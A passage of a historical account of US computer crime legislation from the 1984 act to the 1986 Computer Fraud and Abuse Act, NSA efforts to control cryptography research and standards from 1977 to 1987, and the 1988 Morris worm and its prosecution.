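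Obtaining a customer's records from a bank or a consumer's file from a credit bureau in the same way became a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison.

The third offence, also a misdemeanour, covered computers operated for the federal government. It applied when an intruder used, changed, destroyed or disclosed information in the computer, or kept authorized users out of it, and this affected the computer's operation. A second conviction for either misdemeanour could bring ten years in prison.

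All three offences also applied to people who had permission to use the computer but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend".

Hughes had wanted two more offences, but the Senate had them removed in the final negotiations. The first would have made it a felony to use unauthorized access for a fraud that gained $5,000 or more within a year. The second would have made any unauthorized access that led to a gain or loss of $5,000 a misdemeanour. Both would have applied wherever the conduct affected interstate or foreign commerce. Without them, the act gave private companies no protection except for customer records at banks and credit bureaus. It would not have covered the worst of the break-ins that the FBI described in 1983, the New York company's tampering with a Californian competitor's records.

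The act did deal with two of Taber's complaints about Ribicoff's bill. Its definition of a computer excluded hand-held calculators and automated typewriters, and employees who merely used their employer's machine for their own purposes committed no offence.

### Few cases

In May 1985 Keeney told Hughes's subcommittee that the new section was "seriously defective" and of only limited help to prosecutors. He thought the classified information felony was largely redundant, because other statutes covered the same secrets with the same or harsher penalties. The financial offence protected individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it did not cover a stranger reading a corporation's bank records. The government computer offence was the most awkward, because a House report suggested that prosecutors had to show an effect on the operation of the government, and a trespasser who reads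 a few files rarely has such an effect.

Prosecutors told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that a misdemeanour might not be worth prosecuting. Keeney, of the Justice Department, gave Representative Hughes no count of prosecutions, and OTA could draw only on what it called "limited experience". In June 1986 the Congressional Budget Office said the department was pursuing computer offences under other laws, and it expected that a better statute would not change enforcement much.

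A later count is consistent with that expectation. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Summary of Findings* covers convictions between January 1989 and April 1993, after Congress had rewritten the 1984 offences and added three more. The commission found 76 cases with a conviction under the federal computer crime section, about 18 a year nationwide, and its staff could examine 50 of them.

| Offence | First enacted | Convictions among the 50 cases |
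|---|---|---|
| Obtaining classified information | 1984 | 0 |
| Obtaining financial records | 1984 | 12 |
| Entering government computers | 1984 | 5 |
| Fraud by computer | 1986 | 27 |
| Damage | 1986 | 1 |
| Trafficking in passwords | 1986 | 6 |

One defendant appears twice, so the column adds up to 51. Even the convictions over financial records were mostly about money, since ten of the 12 defendants had committed credit card fraud or altered credit histories to get loans. Very few cases resembled that of the 414s. The commission classed two defendants as browsing, one as showing off and one as a vandal, and courts gave such defendants probation.

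Federal prosecutors could choose among about 40 statutes for computer fraud and often preferred an older one, such as the wire fraud statute, so these figures are a poor guide to how much computer crime there was. They do support Parker's 1982 statement to Congress that prosecutors could handle most known cases under existing laws.

### The 1986 act

In April 1986 Hughes and Senator Paul Trible of Virginia introduced identical bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version unanimously in June and explained it clause by clause in Senate Report 99-432, published on 3 September. Congress then passed the committee's text with small additions, such as protection for the records of credit card issuers. The bill became law on 16 October 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

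The CFAA kept the three offences of 1984 in revised form and added three more. The first new offence was computer fraud, a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. It required intent to defraud and access that was unauthorized or exceeded what the user was allowed. The user also had to further the fraud and obtain something of value through that access.

The Justice Department had opposed requiring proof that a defendant lacked authority, arguing that a thief is a thief whether or not he has a valid password. It lost that argument but got Hughes's $5,000 minimum removed. Keeney's example against the minimum was a bank employee who diverts two or three cents a month from hundreds of accounts. Even 999 accounts at three cents a month would yield less than $360 a year, so the example is a fairly good argument for a threshold.

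The second new offence, also a five-year felony, applied to anyone who entered a computer without authorization and then altered, damaged or destroyed information, or kept authorized users out. The victims' combined losses had to reach $1,000 within a year. The committee wanted these losses to include computer time, the cost of restoring data, and even an investor's losses after relying on a market analysis that someone had doctored. No financial loss was necessary if the intruder changed, or potentially changed, a patient's medical care. The committee added this provision with Sloan-Kettering in mind, and specified that prosecutors did not have to show that any patient received the wrong treatment.

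The third offence was trafficking in passwords, a misdemeanour aimed at "pirate bulletin boards". The committee cited a newspaper report of three such boards in Virginia that carried advice on breaking into the computers of the Defense Department and the Republican National Committee. It wanted courts to read "password" broadly enough to include long explanations of how to get into someone's computer. On that reading, a published guide to a security weakness could count as a password, and only the requirement of intent to defraud protected its author.

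The fraud and damage offences applied to a "Federal interest computer", meaning a computer that the government or a financial institution used, or any computer involved in a crime that used machines in at least two states. The multistate provision brought in private companies for the first time.

### How the drafters narrowed the law

The Senate Judiciary Committee made several of its choices to address specific worries about overreach. The 1984 misdemeanours applied to anyone who acted "knowingly", and courts took a person to act knowingly if he was aware that a result was practically certain to follow. The committee feared that if an employee knowingly signed on to a terminal and then opened someone else's file by mistake, a jury might infer that he had been practically certain he would open the wrong file. So the state-of-mind requirement for the financial and government computer offences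 became "intentionally", which meant that entering without permission had to be the person's conscious objective. The committee expected someone who had entered by accident to leave at once. If he realized his mistake and stayed, he was committing a crime.

The new damage offence also used "intentionally", but the word applied to the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors did not also have to prove that the damage was intentional.

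The committee also tried to keep trespass separate from theft. Every intruder uses some computer time, which is worth money, so if that use counted as fraud, even the briefest break-in would be a felony. The committee therefore excluded cases in which the intruder obtained only the use of the computer, and left long or repeated intrusions to the damage offence. It also refused to copy the mail and wire fraud statutes, because a swindler who merely used a computer to add up his expected takings might then be guilty of computer fraud.

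Government employees received the most careful treatment, largely because of two senators, Charles Mathias of Maryland and Patrick Leahy of Vermont. Under the 1984 wording, an employee who disclosed information from a government computer without clear authority to use it risked prosecution, even if the Freedom of Information Act required the agency to release that information to anyone who asked. Mathias and Leahy argued that a prudent employee would refuse such requests. They had persuaded the Senate to narrow the offence in October 1984, with no opposing votes, but the House did not act on their amendment before the spending measure superseded the bill.

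Hughes thought the worry about whistleblowers was misplaced, because they would normally have permission to use the computer. OTA pointed out that an agency could argue that the permission did not cover leaking.

In 1986 the committee rewrote the offence as a simple trespass and confined it to outsiders. Employees who looked at data they were not supposed to see in their own department's computers, or used a terminal there without authorization, would face administrative sanctions instead. But a Labor Department employee who got into an FBI computer counted as an outsider. The committee accepted that a few serious cases inside departments might escape prosecution. Mathias and Leahy accepted the opposite risk, that the law would cover harmless access between agencies, which often shared data without formal agreements. They relied on prosecutors to leave those cases alone.

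Some people had urged Congress to pass the most sweeping statute possible, because several states had no comprehensive law of their own. The committee rejected this and limited federal jurisdiction to cases with "a compelling Federal interest". Congress also did not include forfeiture of hackers' computers. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted that teenage hackers often did not own the machines they used.

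### A teenager in a hospital computer

To see how the two acts worked, suppose a 17-year-old dials into a private hospital's computer, guesses the password, reads some patients' records and hangs up without changing anything.

Under the 1984 act he commits no federal computer offence, because the hospital is not a bank, a credit bureau or a government agency. Even the clauses that the Senate removed would probably not have covered him, since he neither gained $5,000 nor caused anyone else to lose that much.

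He commits no offence under the 1986 act either, even if he calls from across the country. He alters nothing and keeps nobody out of the system, so he does no damage as the act defines it. He has no intent to defraud, and he does not pass the password on. The outcome changes if the hospital is federal or he alters a record.

| What the teenager does | 1984 act | 1986 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reads records at a private hospital | No offence | No offence |
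| Reads records on a federal hospital's own computer | Misdemeanour only if he used or disclosed information and affected operations | Misdemeanour |
| Alters a patient's treatment record at a private hospital in another state | No offence | Felony, up to five years |
| Does the same at a private hospital in his own state | No offence | Usually no offence |

The last entry includes the word "usually" because the hospital's computer might also do work for the government, or the call might pass through a computer in another state.

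The 414s' intrusion into Sloan-Kettering's computer would have been a felony under the 1986 act. They called from Wisconsin to New York, intending to get in, and erased files worth about $1,500, just above the act's threshold. It would still have been a felony even though they erased the files by accident.

The financial records offence, in the first row of the table, is harder to defend. The committee described it as a protection of privacy and specified that merely looking at the data broke the law. So a hacker who looked at a stranger's bank balance committed a federal crime, but one who read the stranger's cancer records did not. Ron Wyden had proposed making unauthorized access to medical records a misdemeanour and tampering with them a felony. The administration thought medical records were a matter for the states unless they belonged to a federal agency. OTA noted that nobody had closely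 studied how common or serious the threat to medical records was.

### "Access" and "authorization"

Neither act defined "authorization", although the statute depended on it. OTA had suggested a definition, taken from a proposed amendment to Virginia's law and very close to one that Connecticut already used. Under it, a person lacked authority if he had no permission from the owner and no reasonable grounds to think he had it. He would have a defence if he reasonably believed the owner would have let him in free of charge, or if he could not reasonably have known that he lacked permission. The second defence would have fitted the case of Charles Lund, the doctoral student whose adviser forgot to arrange his computer account.

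The 1986 act did not define "authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The new term replaced a 1984 phrase about using access for purposes the authorization did not cover, and a congressional committee described the change as a simplification. It is unclear whether the new term still covered someone who looks up a record he is allowed to see, but for a reason his employer forbids.

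The committee encouraged owners to write clear statements of who could use what. That was sensible advice, but it meant that the owner's rules largely determined what was a crime. The committee applied the same reasoning to "time bombs", which some software suppliers built into their programs to shut them off when a customer stopped paying. It said a supplier who used one would not be guilty of locking out an authorized user, because a customer who had not paid was no longer authorized, which meant that breaking a contract could end a person's authorization.

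"Access" had no definition either. The committee described a man whose computer had repeatedly dialled a company's system without getting in, while the company paid the network charges. It wanted such conduct to be punishable if the charges exceeded $1,000, but the damage offence applied only to someone who "accesses" a computer. The man may have accessed the company's computer by reaching its password prompt, or he may have accessed only the network's machines. The administration's 1984 draft would have settled the point by defining access to include merely communicating with a computer, but under that definition, dialling a wrong number could be access. Kerr (2003), in *Cybercrime's Scope*, a law review article on these statutes, concluded that nobody knew what "access" meant or when it became unauthorized.

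The damage offence also excluded insiders, because it applied only to people who had got in without authorization. An employee with a valid account who wiped his company's files did not commit it. Nelson's staff had found a similar case in Florida in 1982, and it would have been covered by the administration's draft, which punished unauthorized damage however the offender had got in. The committee deliberately restricted the offence to outsiders, in the same year that OTA reported that insiders were by far the greater danger. Insiders who stole money could face the new fraud charge, but those who only caused damage were left to the states.

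### Owners and states

Respondents to the American Bar Association's survey overwhelmingly supported a federal statute against computer crime, but they considered better self-protection by private business the most effective way to stop it. They also thought that industry and individual users, not government, had the main responsibility for controlling it. The Senate Judiciary Committee strongly agreed, and it also called for education to dispel the idea that computer crimes were glamorous, harmless pranks.

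The 1986 act did not require owners to secure their computers. If a hospital used "test" as a password, the FBI could still pursue whoever guessed it. OTA compared this to stealing from an unlocked car, which is still theft. But it warned that legislation alone would not solve the problem, and some of the computer professionals it consulted thought careless owners made the need for new laws look more urgent than it was. One participant in its discussions argued that the country should not discourage young hackers, since many good programmers had started by exploring other people's systems. OTA called this view controversial but took it as a warning against heavy penalties for harmless experiments.

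The 1986 act did nothing to improve the statistics either. Only 25 of the 130 federal agencies that answered OTA's questions had a procedure for tracking computer crime. OTA thought a large, well-funded survey of victims by an impartial body would be worthwhile, and several rival bills would have required regular reports to Congress on how the law affected federal jurisdiction, but the act included neither.

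The federal acts assumed that the states would handle most cases. By late 1985, 45 states had passed computer crime laws, which differed widely. Virginia had created five offences, including computer trespass and invasion of privacy by computer, and some states had made it a crime to use an employer's computer for personal work. Trade groups drafted model bills, and one lawyer suggested that the body that writes uniform state laws should draft a common one. Some prosecutors told Nycum and Parker that grand juries could not follow the technical evidence, and that defendants fought hardest in cases of electronic trespass.

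The five states without a computer crime law were Arkansas, Indiana, Vermont, West Virginia and New York. If a teenager in Brooklyn had dialled into the computer at Sloan-Kettering, in New York, at the end of 1985 and changed a patient's radiation dose, he would have broken no computer crime law, state or federal. Prosecutors would have had to look for an older law to charge him under.

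## Government control of cryptography and computer security, 1977 to 1987

The 1986 act left computer owners to choose their own safeguards. Encryption was one of the best, and part of the government had spent the previous decade trying to limit who could study, sell or export it. The National Security Agency (NSA) both protected the American government's secret communications and intercepted foreign ones, so strong encryption helped and hindered its work.

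### Encryption on the arms list

Until the mid-1970s, few people outside governments wanted encryption. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), the government could protect its interests in those years by classifying research, controlling patents and exports, and employing most of the experts. This probably did little harm to private business.

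The export controls came from arms law. Congress gave the executive branch power over weapons exports in a 1954 statute, which it replaced with the Arms Export Control Act in 1976. Under this power, the State Department issued the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), whose munitions list included speech scramblers, privacy devices and cryptographic devices as "auxiliary military equipment". Another category covered technical data about anything on the list.

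An exporter of cryptographic devices had to get a licence from the State Department's Office of Munitions Control, even if the device was unclassified and the buyer was in a friendly country. The department could refuse a licence whenever it thought this advisable for reasons of world peace, national security or foreign policy. These exports were worth only $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

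In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government data, with technical help from the NSA. The bureau published the whole method, and businesses began to use it. But devices that used DES, and technical data about them, stayed on the munitions list, for reasons the published standard did not explain. An American firm therefore needed an arms licence to export a device that used DES.

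The list named devices but not software. A program would most naturally have counted as technical data, though the distinction between devices and technical data was already weak. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that microprocessors had made it trivial to turn a theoretical procedure into a machine that encrypts.

Technical data was also the category that worried academics. Under the deemed-export rule, a talk at an open scientific meeting could need a licence, and researchers had to work out for themselves whether it did. The State Department issued a clarification in February 1980, but the House Committee on Government Operations thought it clarified little. Because the committee knew of little enforcement, it thought the main danger to researchers was the vagueness of the rules.

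### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society to which he belonged, about an upcoming symposium that included several papers on new kinds of encryption. He warned that presenting them could expose the speakers and the institute to prosecution under the 1976 act. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982).

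The speakers included Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers who worked on public-key cryptography, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In older ciphers, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can communicate. In a public-key system, each user has two related keys and publishes one. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. Strangers can therefore communicate secretly without meeting to exchange a key, which is very useful to businesses but unwelcome to an agency that intercepts communications.

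The institute went ahead with the symposium. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers, so that the universities would support the presenters if there was legal trouble. The government did nothing, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

His reading of the rules was plausible, though. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas without prior permission. The office added that review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. The government left the regulations unchanged and kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee published it in 1980.

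Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA, told that subcommittee he thought the opinion was wrong. He had some support from a 1978 case about missile data, in which a federal appeals court upheld the arms regulations but read them narrowly, as covering only data closely related to specific items on the list. The Justice Department's lawyers replied that the case did not settle the question for cryptographic ideas, and no court settled it until the 1990s.

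### Patents and grants

The NSA also had influence over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency said disclosing it would harm national security. Davida's university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office warned him that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date and offered no means of appeal. Inventors in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler.

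Both orders became news, and the government lifted them within months. Inman called the first a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the second when his reviewers disagreed, reasoning that in doubtful cases "we should err on the side of national security". The NSA then required a board of senior staff to approve any new request. It also cancelled 62 old orders in one year. By 1980 seven remained, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old, so the power had little effect.

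Research grants caused a longer dispute. In 1975 a researcher with ties to the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds much university science, that only the NSA could legally pay for cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers found no such law, and the NSA's lawyers knew of none. Two NSA officials visited in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. When the foundation said it had already checked, one of the officials said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The foundation agreed to send the NSA proposals for comment, but would not accept secret reviews that opposed a project without saying why.

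In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the best-known public-key system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them instead. Adleman declined, because he did not know what would happen to his funding if the agency wanted to classify his work and he refused. The foundation approved his grant in December, on condition that if any results might need classifying, he hold them back for up to 60 days while it reviewed them.

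### Inman's argument

In October 1978, Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. In a public speech in January 1979, he said that unrestricted private work on cryptography posed "clear risks to the national security".

His reasoning was stronger than the agency's clumsy conduct suggests. The NSA could read some foreign messages because the governments sending them did not know their ciphers were weak. If an American professor published the same weakness, those governments could change their ciphers, and the United States would lose the source. Because nobody can recall a published method, a secrecy order works only before publication, as Davida's case had shown. The government would therefore have to act before anyone could be sure that a paper was harmful.

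Publication could also endanger American codes if an academic worked out principles that the NSA's own machines relied on. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the agency was designing equipment to serve until 2030, and that some equipment from shortly after the Second World War was still in use. Such a discovery might therefore expose devices that the government could not replace for years.

Inman conceded in 1980 that no idea published so far was new to the government, but he worried about what the same bright people might do in ten years. Foreign governments may well have known less than the NSA, so a paper that contained nothing new to the agency could still have helped them. He told the subcommittee that American publications had, in documented cases, caused the country to lose intelligence. He said the House intelligence committee had seen these cases, but he could not describe them in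 public.

His proposals were fairly moderate. Restrictions would cover only a central core of critical information, the government would carry the burden of proof, a court would review each decision, and anyone who lost money would receive compensation. At other times he pointed to the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. The House Committee on Government Operations feared that cryptography would acquire the same status by regulation or agreement, without a vote in Congress.

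David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking who testified beside Inman, thought that policing ideas was impossible and that trying would do more harm than good. An editor of the journal *Cryptologia* complained that the NSA had classified a paper by the American codebreaker William Friedman after it had circulated worldwide for 30 years. There was also a security argument against government control. As American businesses came to depend on electronic records, foreign agents might do damage by altering them, and good encryption was one defence. Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could itself impair national security.

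Inman was right that publication is irreversible, which is a reason for controls that work early. That reason is much weaker if foreign researchers can publish the same thing. By 1987 information security was an active research field in western Europe and Japan, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed foreign innovation among the risks to American intelligence that no American policy could control.

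### Two hundred papers

The dispute over the secrecy orders led the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The members agreed to assume that some secrecy was necessary, but they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much. Partly for that reason, they decided against making authors submit their papers to the NSA.

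In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who objected could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or comply. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could separate basic research from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

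The NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982. It found security implications in two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. By 1984 authors had submitted about 200 papers, and the NSA had challenged nine. Authors modified six of those and withdrew three, according to agency figures reported by the Office of Technology Assessment.

So the scheme did little to slow research. Wallerstein had estimated that the whole field had a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, which suggests that the NSA saw a large share of their work. The figures don't measure how much the scheme protected, because nobody outside the agency could tell whether the three withdrawn papers mattered, and the count leaves out authors who refused to submit and projects that researchers avoided. The NSA still feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical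 breakthrough might slip through, since journals considered manuscripts while the agency read them.

The method suited cryptography unusually well because most of the researchers knew each other, the reviewing agency understood the papers as well as anyone, and few papers caused a problem. Wallerstein warned that other sciences did not meet these conditions.

### Fundamental research

Officials were applying export rules to those other sciences too. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from one meeting of optical engineers, about eleven times as many as the NSA had challenged in cryptography by 1984. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open scientific communication were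 a minor source of it. The panel warned that security through secrecy would eventually weaken American technology.

President Reagan responded in 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under it, fundamental research, defined as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, was to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the agency funding it had to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. Agencies could no longer restrict unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

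*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in Physics Today that November, called the directive a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a loophole. The directive and its covering memorandum made an exception for applicable statutes, which included the export control laws that had caused much of the trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the directive had failed to resolve the issue. The directive did give universities a clear rule to cite against restrictive grant conditions, but it changed less for cryptographers because cryptography was on the munitions list.

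### The NSA and civilian computers

While the NSA was trying to slow the spread of encryption knowledge, it also worried that Americans protected their communications too little. Soviet interception of unclassified telephone and data traffic inside the United States had prompted President Carter to sign a directive in November 1977. The directive made the Defense Department responsible for protecting traffic related to national security and gave the Commerce Department the smaller job of warning other users. Commerce ran seminars for more than 1,500 federal employees before budget cuts ended its programme in 1982. The two departments were also supposed to write a joint national policy on cryptography, but they could not agree and submitted separate ones.

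Reagan's directive of 17 September 1984, NSDD-145, replaced this arrangement with one that covered computers as well as communications. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) stated that both were "highly susceptible to interception" and that foreign nations were using interception technology extensively. It also argued that unclassified facts could reveal secrets when enough of them were combined.

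The directive made the Secretary of Defense responsible for the security of these systems across the government. It named the NSA's director as national manager, with the power to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments" for computer security. The National Bureau of Standards would still issue computer security standards for civilian agencies, but only with the approval of a steering group of senior officials. A committee wrote the detailed policies. Its chair was Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence who had answered Reagan's question about *WarGames*, and 12 of its 22 members came from the defence and national security establishment.

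Under the directive, the NSA could not inspect another department's facilities without approval from that department's head, and the government could only encourage, advise and assist private companies. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) described the directive to Congress as a positive step towards a policy framework. Someone had to take charge, and the NSA had most of the expertise.

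Critics objected that an intelligence agency that worked in secret should not set standards for civilian departments. They also thought the directive conflicted with the Brooks Act, a 1965 statute that gave the job to the standards bureau. The act was named after Jack Brooks of Texas, who now chaired the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1980, his committee had already criticized the NSA's claims over private research.

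In 1986 the NSA announced that from January 1988 it would stop endorsing new products based on DES. It would offer its own secret ciphers instead, sealed inside tamper-proof modules. Companies worried that the agency would restrict how they used the modules, or might be able to read their messages. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the modules to be good and cheap, but thought they would discourage private firms from developing anything better suited to their needs.

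Those needs differed from the NSA's. Most businesses cared more about keeping records accurate than about foreign eavesdroppers. The study predicted that efforts to make companies pay for protection against Soviet interception would fail, because interception did not seem to affect their profits.

### "Sensitive, but unclassified"

The directive had told agencies to protect sensitive information even when it was unclassified, without saying precisely what that was. On 29 October 1986 John Poindexter, the president's national security adviser, issued a definition in *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter 1986). It included anything whose disclosure, loss, misuse, alteration or destruction could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests covered economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and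 law enforcement information, among other kinds, so the definition seems broad enough to cover almost any government file.

The policy required agency heads to decide which of their information was sensitive and to secure the computers that held it. It also applied to the agencies' contractors. It did not require anyone to withhold documents from the public.

But other events made people suspect that the government would soon restrict access to commercial databases. On 11 November a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, told a meeting of the information industry that the department would protect information, including information "within industry", and that the question was which information. She apparently meant to reassure them that the department was concerned only with Soviet access. Newspapers reported that the Air Force had made a secret study of foreign access to Western databases. Officials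 from the FBI, the CIA and the NSA had visited companies that sold access to databases and asked how the companies might control their subscribers. NASA was already refusing to send some unclassified technical publications to foreigners.

Brooks's committee held hearings on 25 and 26 February and 17 March 1987. Librarians, physicists, engineers, civil liberties lawyers and database companies testified, most of them critically. They feared that the government would restrict access to public libraries, scientific journals and commercial databases, and they questioned its authority to withhold unclassified information. Some complained that the NSA's conditions on its ciphers disrupted banks.

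Defense Department officials answered that the directive gave them no power over access to unclassified information, and did not cover private information or anything the public could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. They said the government needed protection to keep citizens' records private and to stop people from gaining unfair advantages in business or evading law enforcement. These aims were reasonable, but none obviously required the involvement of an intelligence agency.

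In March, Frank Carlucci, Poindexter's successor, wrote to Brooks that he was withdrawing the policy and would review NSDD-145. The definition had lasted less than five months. There is little sign that it protected anything, but it united groups that had previously paid little attention to computer security.

### The Computer Security Act

H.R. 145, the bill before Brooks's committee, would make the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards, guidelines and training for unclassified federal computers. The NSA would keep responsibility for classified systems and advise the bureau on the rest. An advisory board, including someone from the NSA, would also assist the bureau. Congress passed the bill at the end of 1987, and Reagan signed it as the Computer Security Act in January 1988.

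The bill's definition of sensitive information was also broad, covering anything whose loss, misuse or unauthorized alteration could harm the national interest, federal programmes or the privacy of individuals. Witnesses who had attacked Poindexter's wording could accept this because a civilian agency would apply it, under a statute Congress had debated in public. They had objected at least as much to who held the power as to its scope.

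While the bill was pending, the Office of Technology Assessment considered three arrangements. It thought giving the NSA full control, or keeping the blurred arrangement under NSDD-145, would do least to separate intelligence work from civilian business. It saw a larger risk in dividing the work, as the bill proposed, that American safeguards would spread abroad and damage intelligence gathering. It did not claim that any option avoided both problems. Its main criticism of the bill was the lack of support for unclassified research, which might have done more than anything else to reduce dependence on the NSA.

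The act settled who was formally in charge. The bureau renewed DES as a federal standard in January 1988, so the NSA's secret modules did not replace it. President Bush signed a revised version of NSDD-145 in July 1990, and the National Security Council (1992) released only part of its text. The act did not change the munitions list, and the bureau still depended on the NSA for expertise in cryptography. The NSA designed the Clipper chip, which the government proposed in 1993 as a new way to encrypt telephone calls.

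## The first big prosecutions and Britain's Computer Misuse Act, 1988 to 1990

In 1988, two years after the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act became law, a student's program stalled thousands of computers in a single night. The student's prosecution showed how the act's wording worked in practice. In early 1990 the Secret Service, which shared responsibility for computer fraud with the FBI, also pursued a newsletter editor, raided a games publisher and searched homes across the country. Britain passed its first hacking statute that summer, after its highest court had ruled that existing law did not cover hacking.

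### The worm

In autumn 1988 Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. He wanted to show how poor security was on the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies. He wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. On 2 November he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell.

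The worm had four ways into a machine. It exploited a flaw in a widely used mail program and another in a program that looked up information about users. It also guessed passwords, and once inside one machine, it could move to others that let that machine's users in without a password.

Morris meant the worm to spread widely but use very little computer time. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he designed the worm to check whether a copy was already running and, if so, not to install another. A programmer could have kept the worm out by making a computer always answer yes to this check, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would try the same machine. A computer tried seventy times could end up with about ten extra copies.

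Users reported the first infections at about nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm was in thousands of machines. When Morris realized what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. University programmers worked out repairs, and by Friday evening, two days after the release, they had cleared the worm from most sites.

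### Six thousand computers

Press accounts said the worm infected about 6,000 computers. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the figure reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10 per cent of the machines at MIT were infected and applying that rate to the whole Internet. The worm infected only certain computer models running one family of the Unix operating system, and the share of such machines at other sites differed from MIT's. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated the total at between 1,000 and 3,000. Nobody made an official count, partly because no organization was responsible for the Internet as a whole.

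The same researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure must be too low if two government laboratories counted correctly, because NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported $100,000. Most of that was staff time. The upper figure is harder to check. The Second Circuit later gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per site, so multiplying a typical cost by the number of sites would not have given a reliable total.

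The worm did not erase files or reveal passwords, but computer experts told GAO that a few changes could have made it erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. In 1986 senators had made a similar claim about what the 414s could have done to cancer patients. The experts' claim was better founded, since the worm had already run on thousands of machines.

The first organized response to the worm came from outside the criminal law. People who spotted the worm had not known whom to tell, and many sites had disconnected from the network, which cut them off from advice about repairs. In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency, which had built the Internet's forerunner, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania. CERT had a staff of five at its centre and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend repairs but had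 no power to order them.

That limit mattered because many of the weaknesses persisted for lack of effort. More than a month after the worm, several manufacturers had still not supplied repairs for the two flaws it had used. In November and December, intruders used a third flaw to enter computers at Livermore and at Mitre, a research organization. The University of California at Berkeley had sent out a repair for that flaw in October, but one manufacturer had not, and Mitre had missed one machine. GAO pointed out that publishing a repair also told intruders where to look. Still, CERT could work on the flaws themselves, which a prosecution would have left in place.

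### What Morris intended

In its June 1989 report, GAO doubted that the 1986 act fitted the case. Congress had not defined key terms, so it was unclear whether a program that arrived by electronic mail, a permitted route, had entered without authorization, or whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use. Two bills in Congress proposed specific offences for spreading viruses.

Prosecutors went ahead with the act's damage offence, and a jury convicted Morris. In May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He could have gone to prison for up to five years.

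On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, so prosecutors had to prove that he had meant to stop people using their computers. He had some support from the House committee, which had described the offence as "malicious damage". The government answered that the 1984 statute had put "knowingly" in front of both the access and the harm, whereas in 1986 Congress had put "intentionally" only in front of the access. In 1991 the Second Circuit agreed with the government. It added that Congress had chosen the stricter word to spare people who entered by accident, a reason that applied only to the access.

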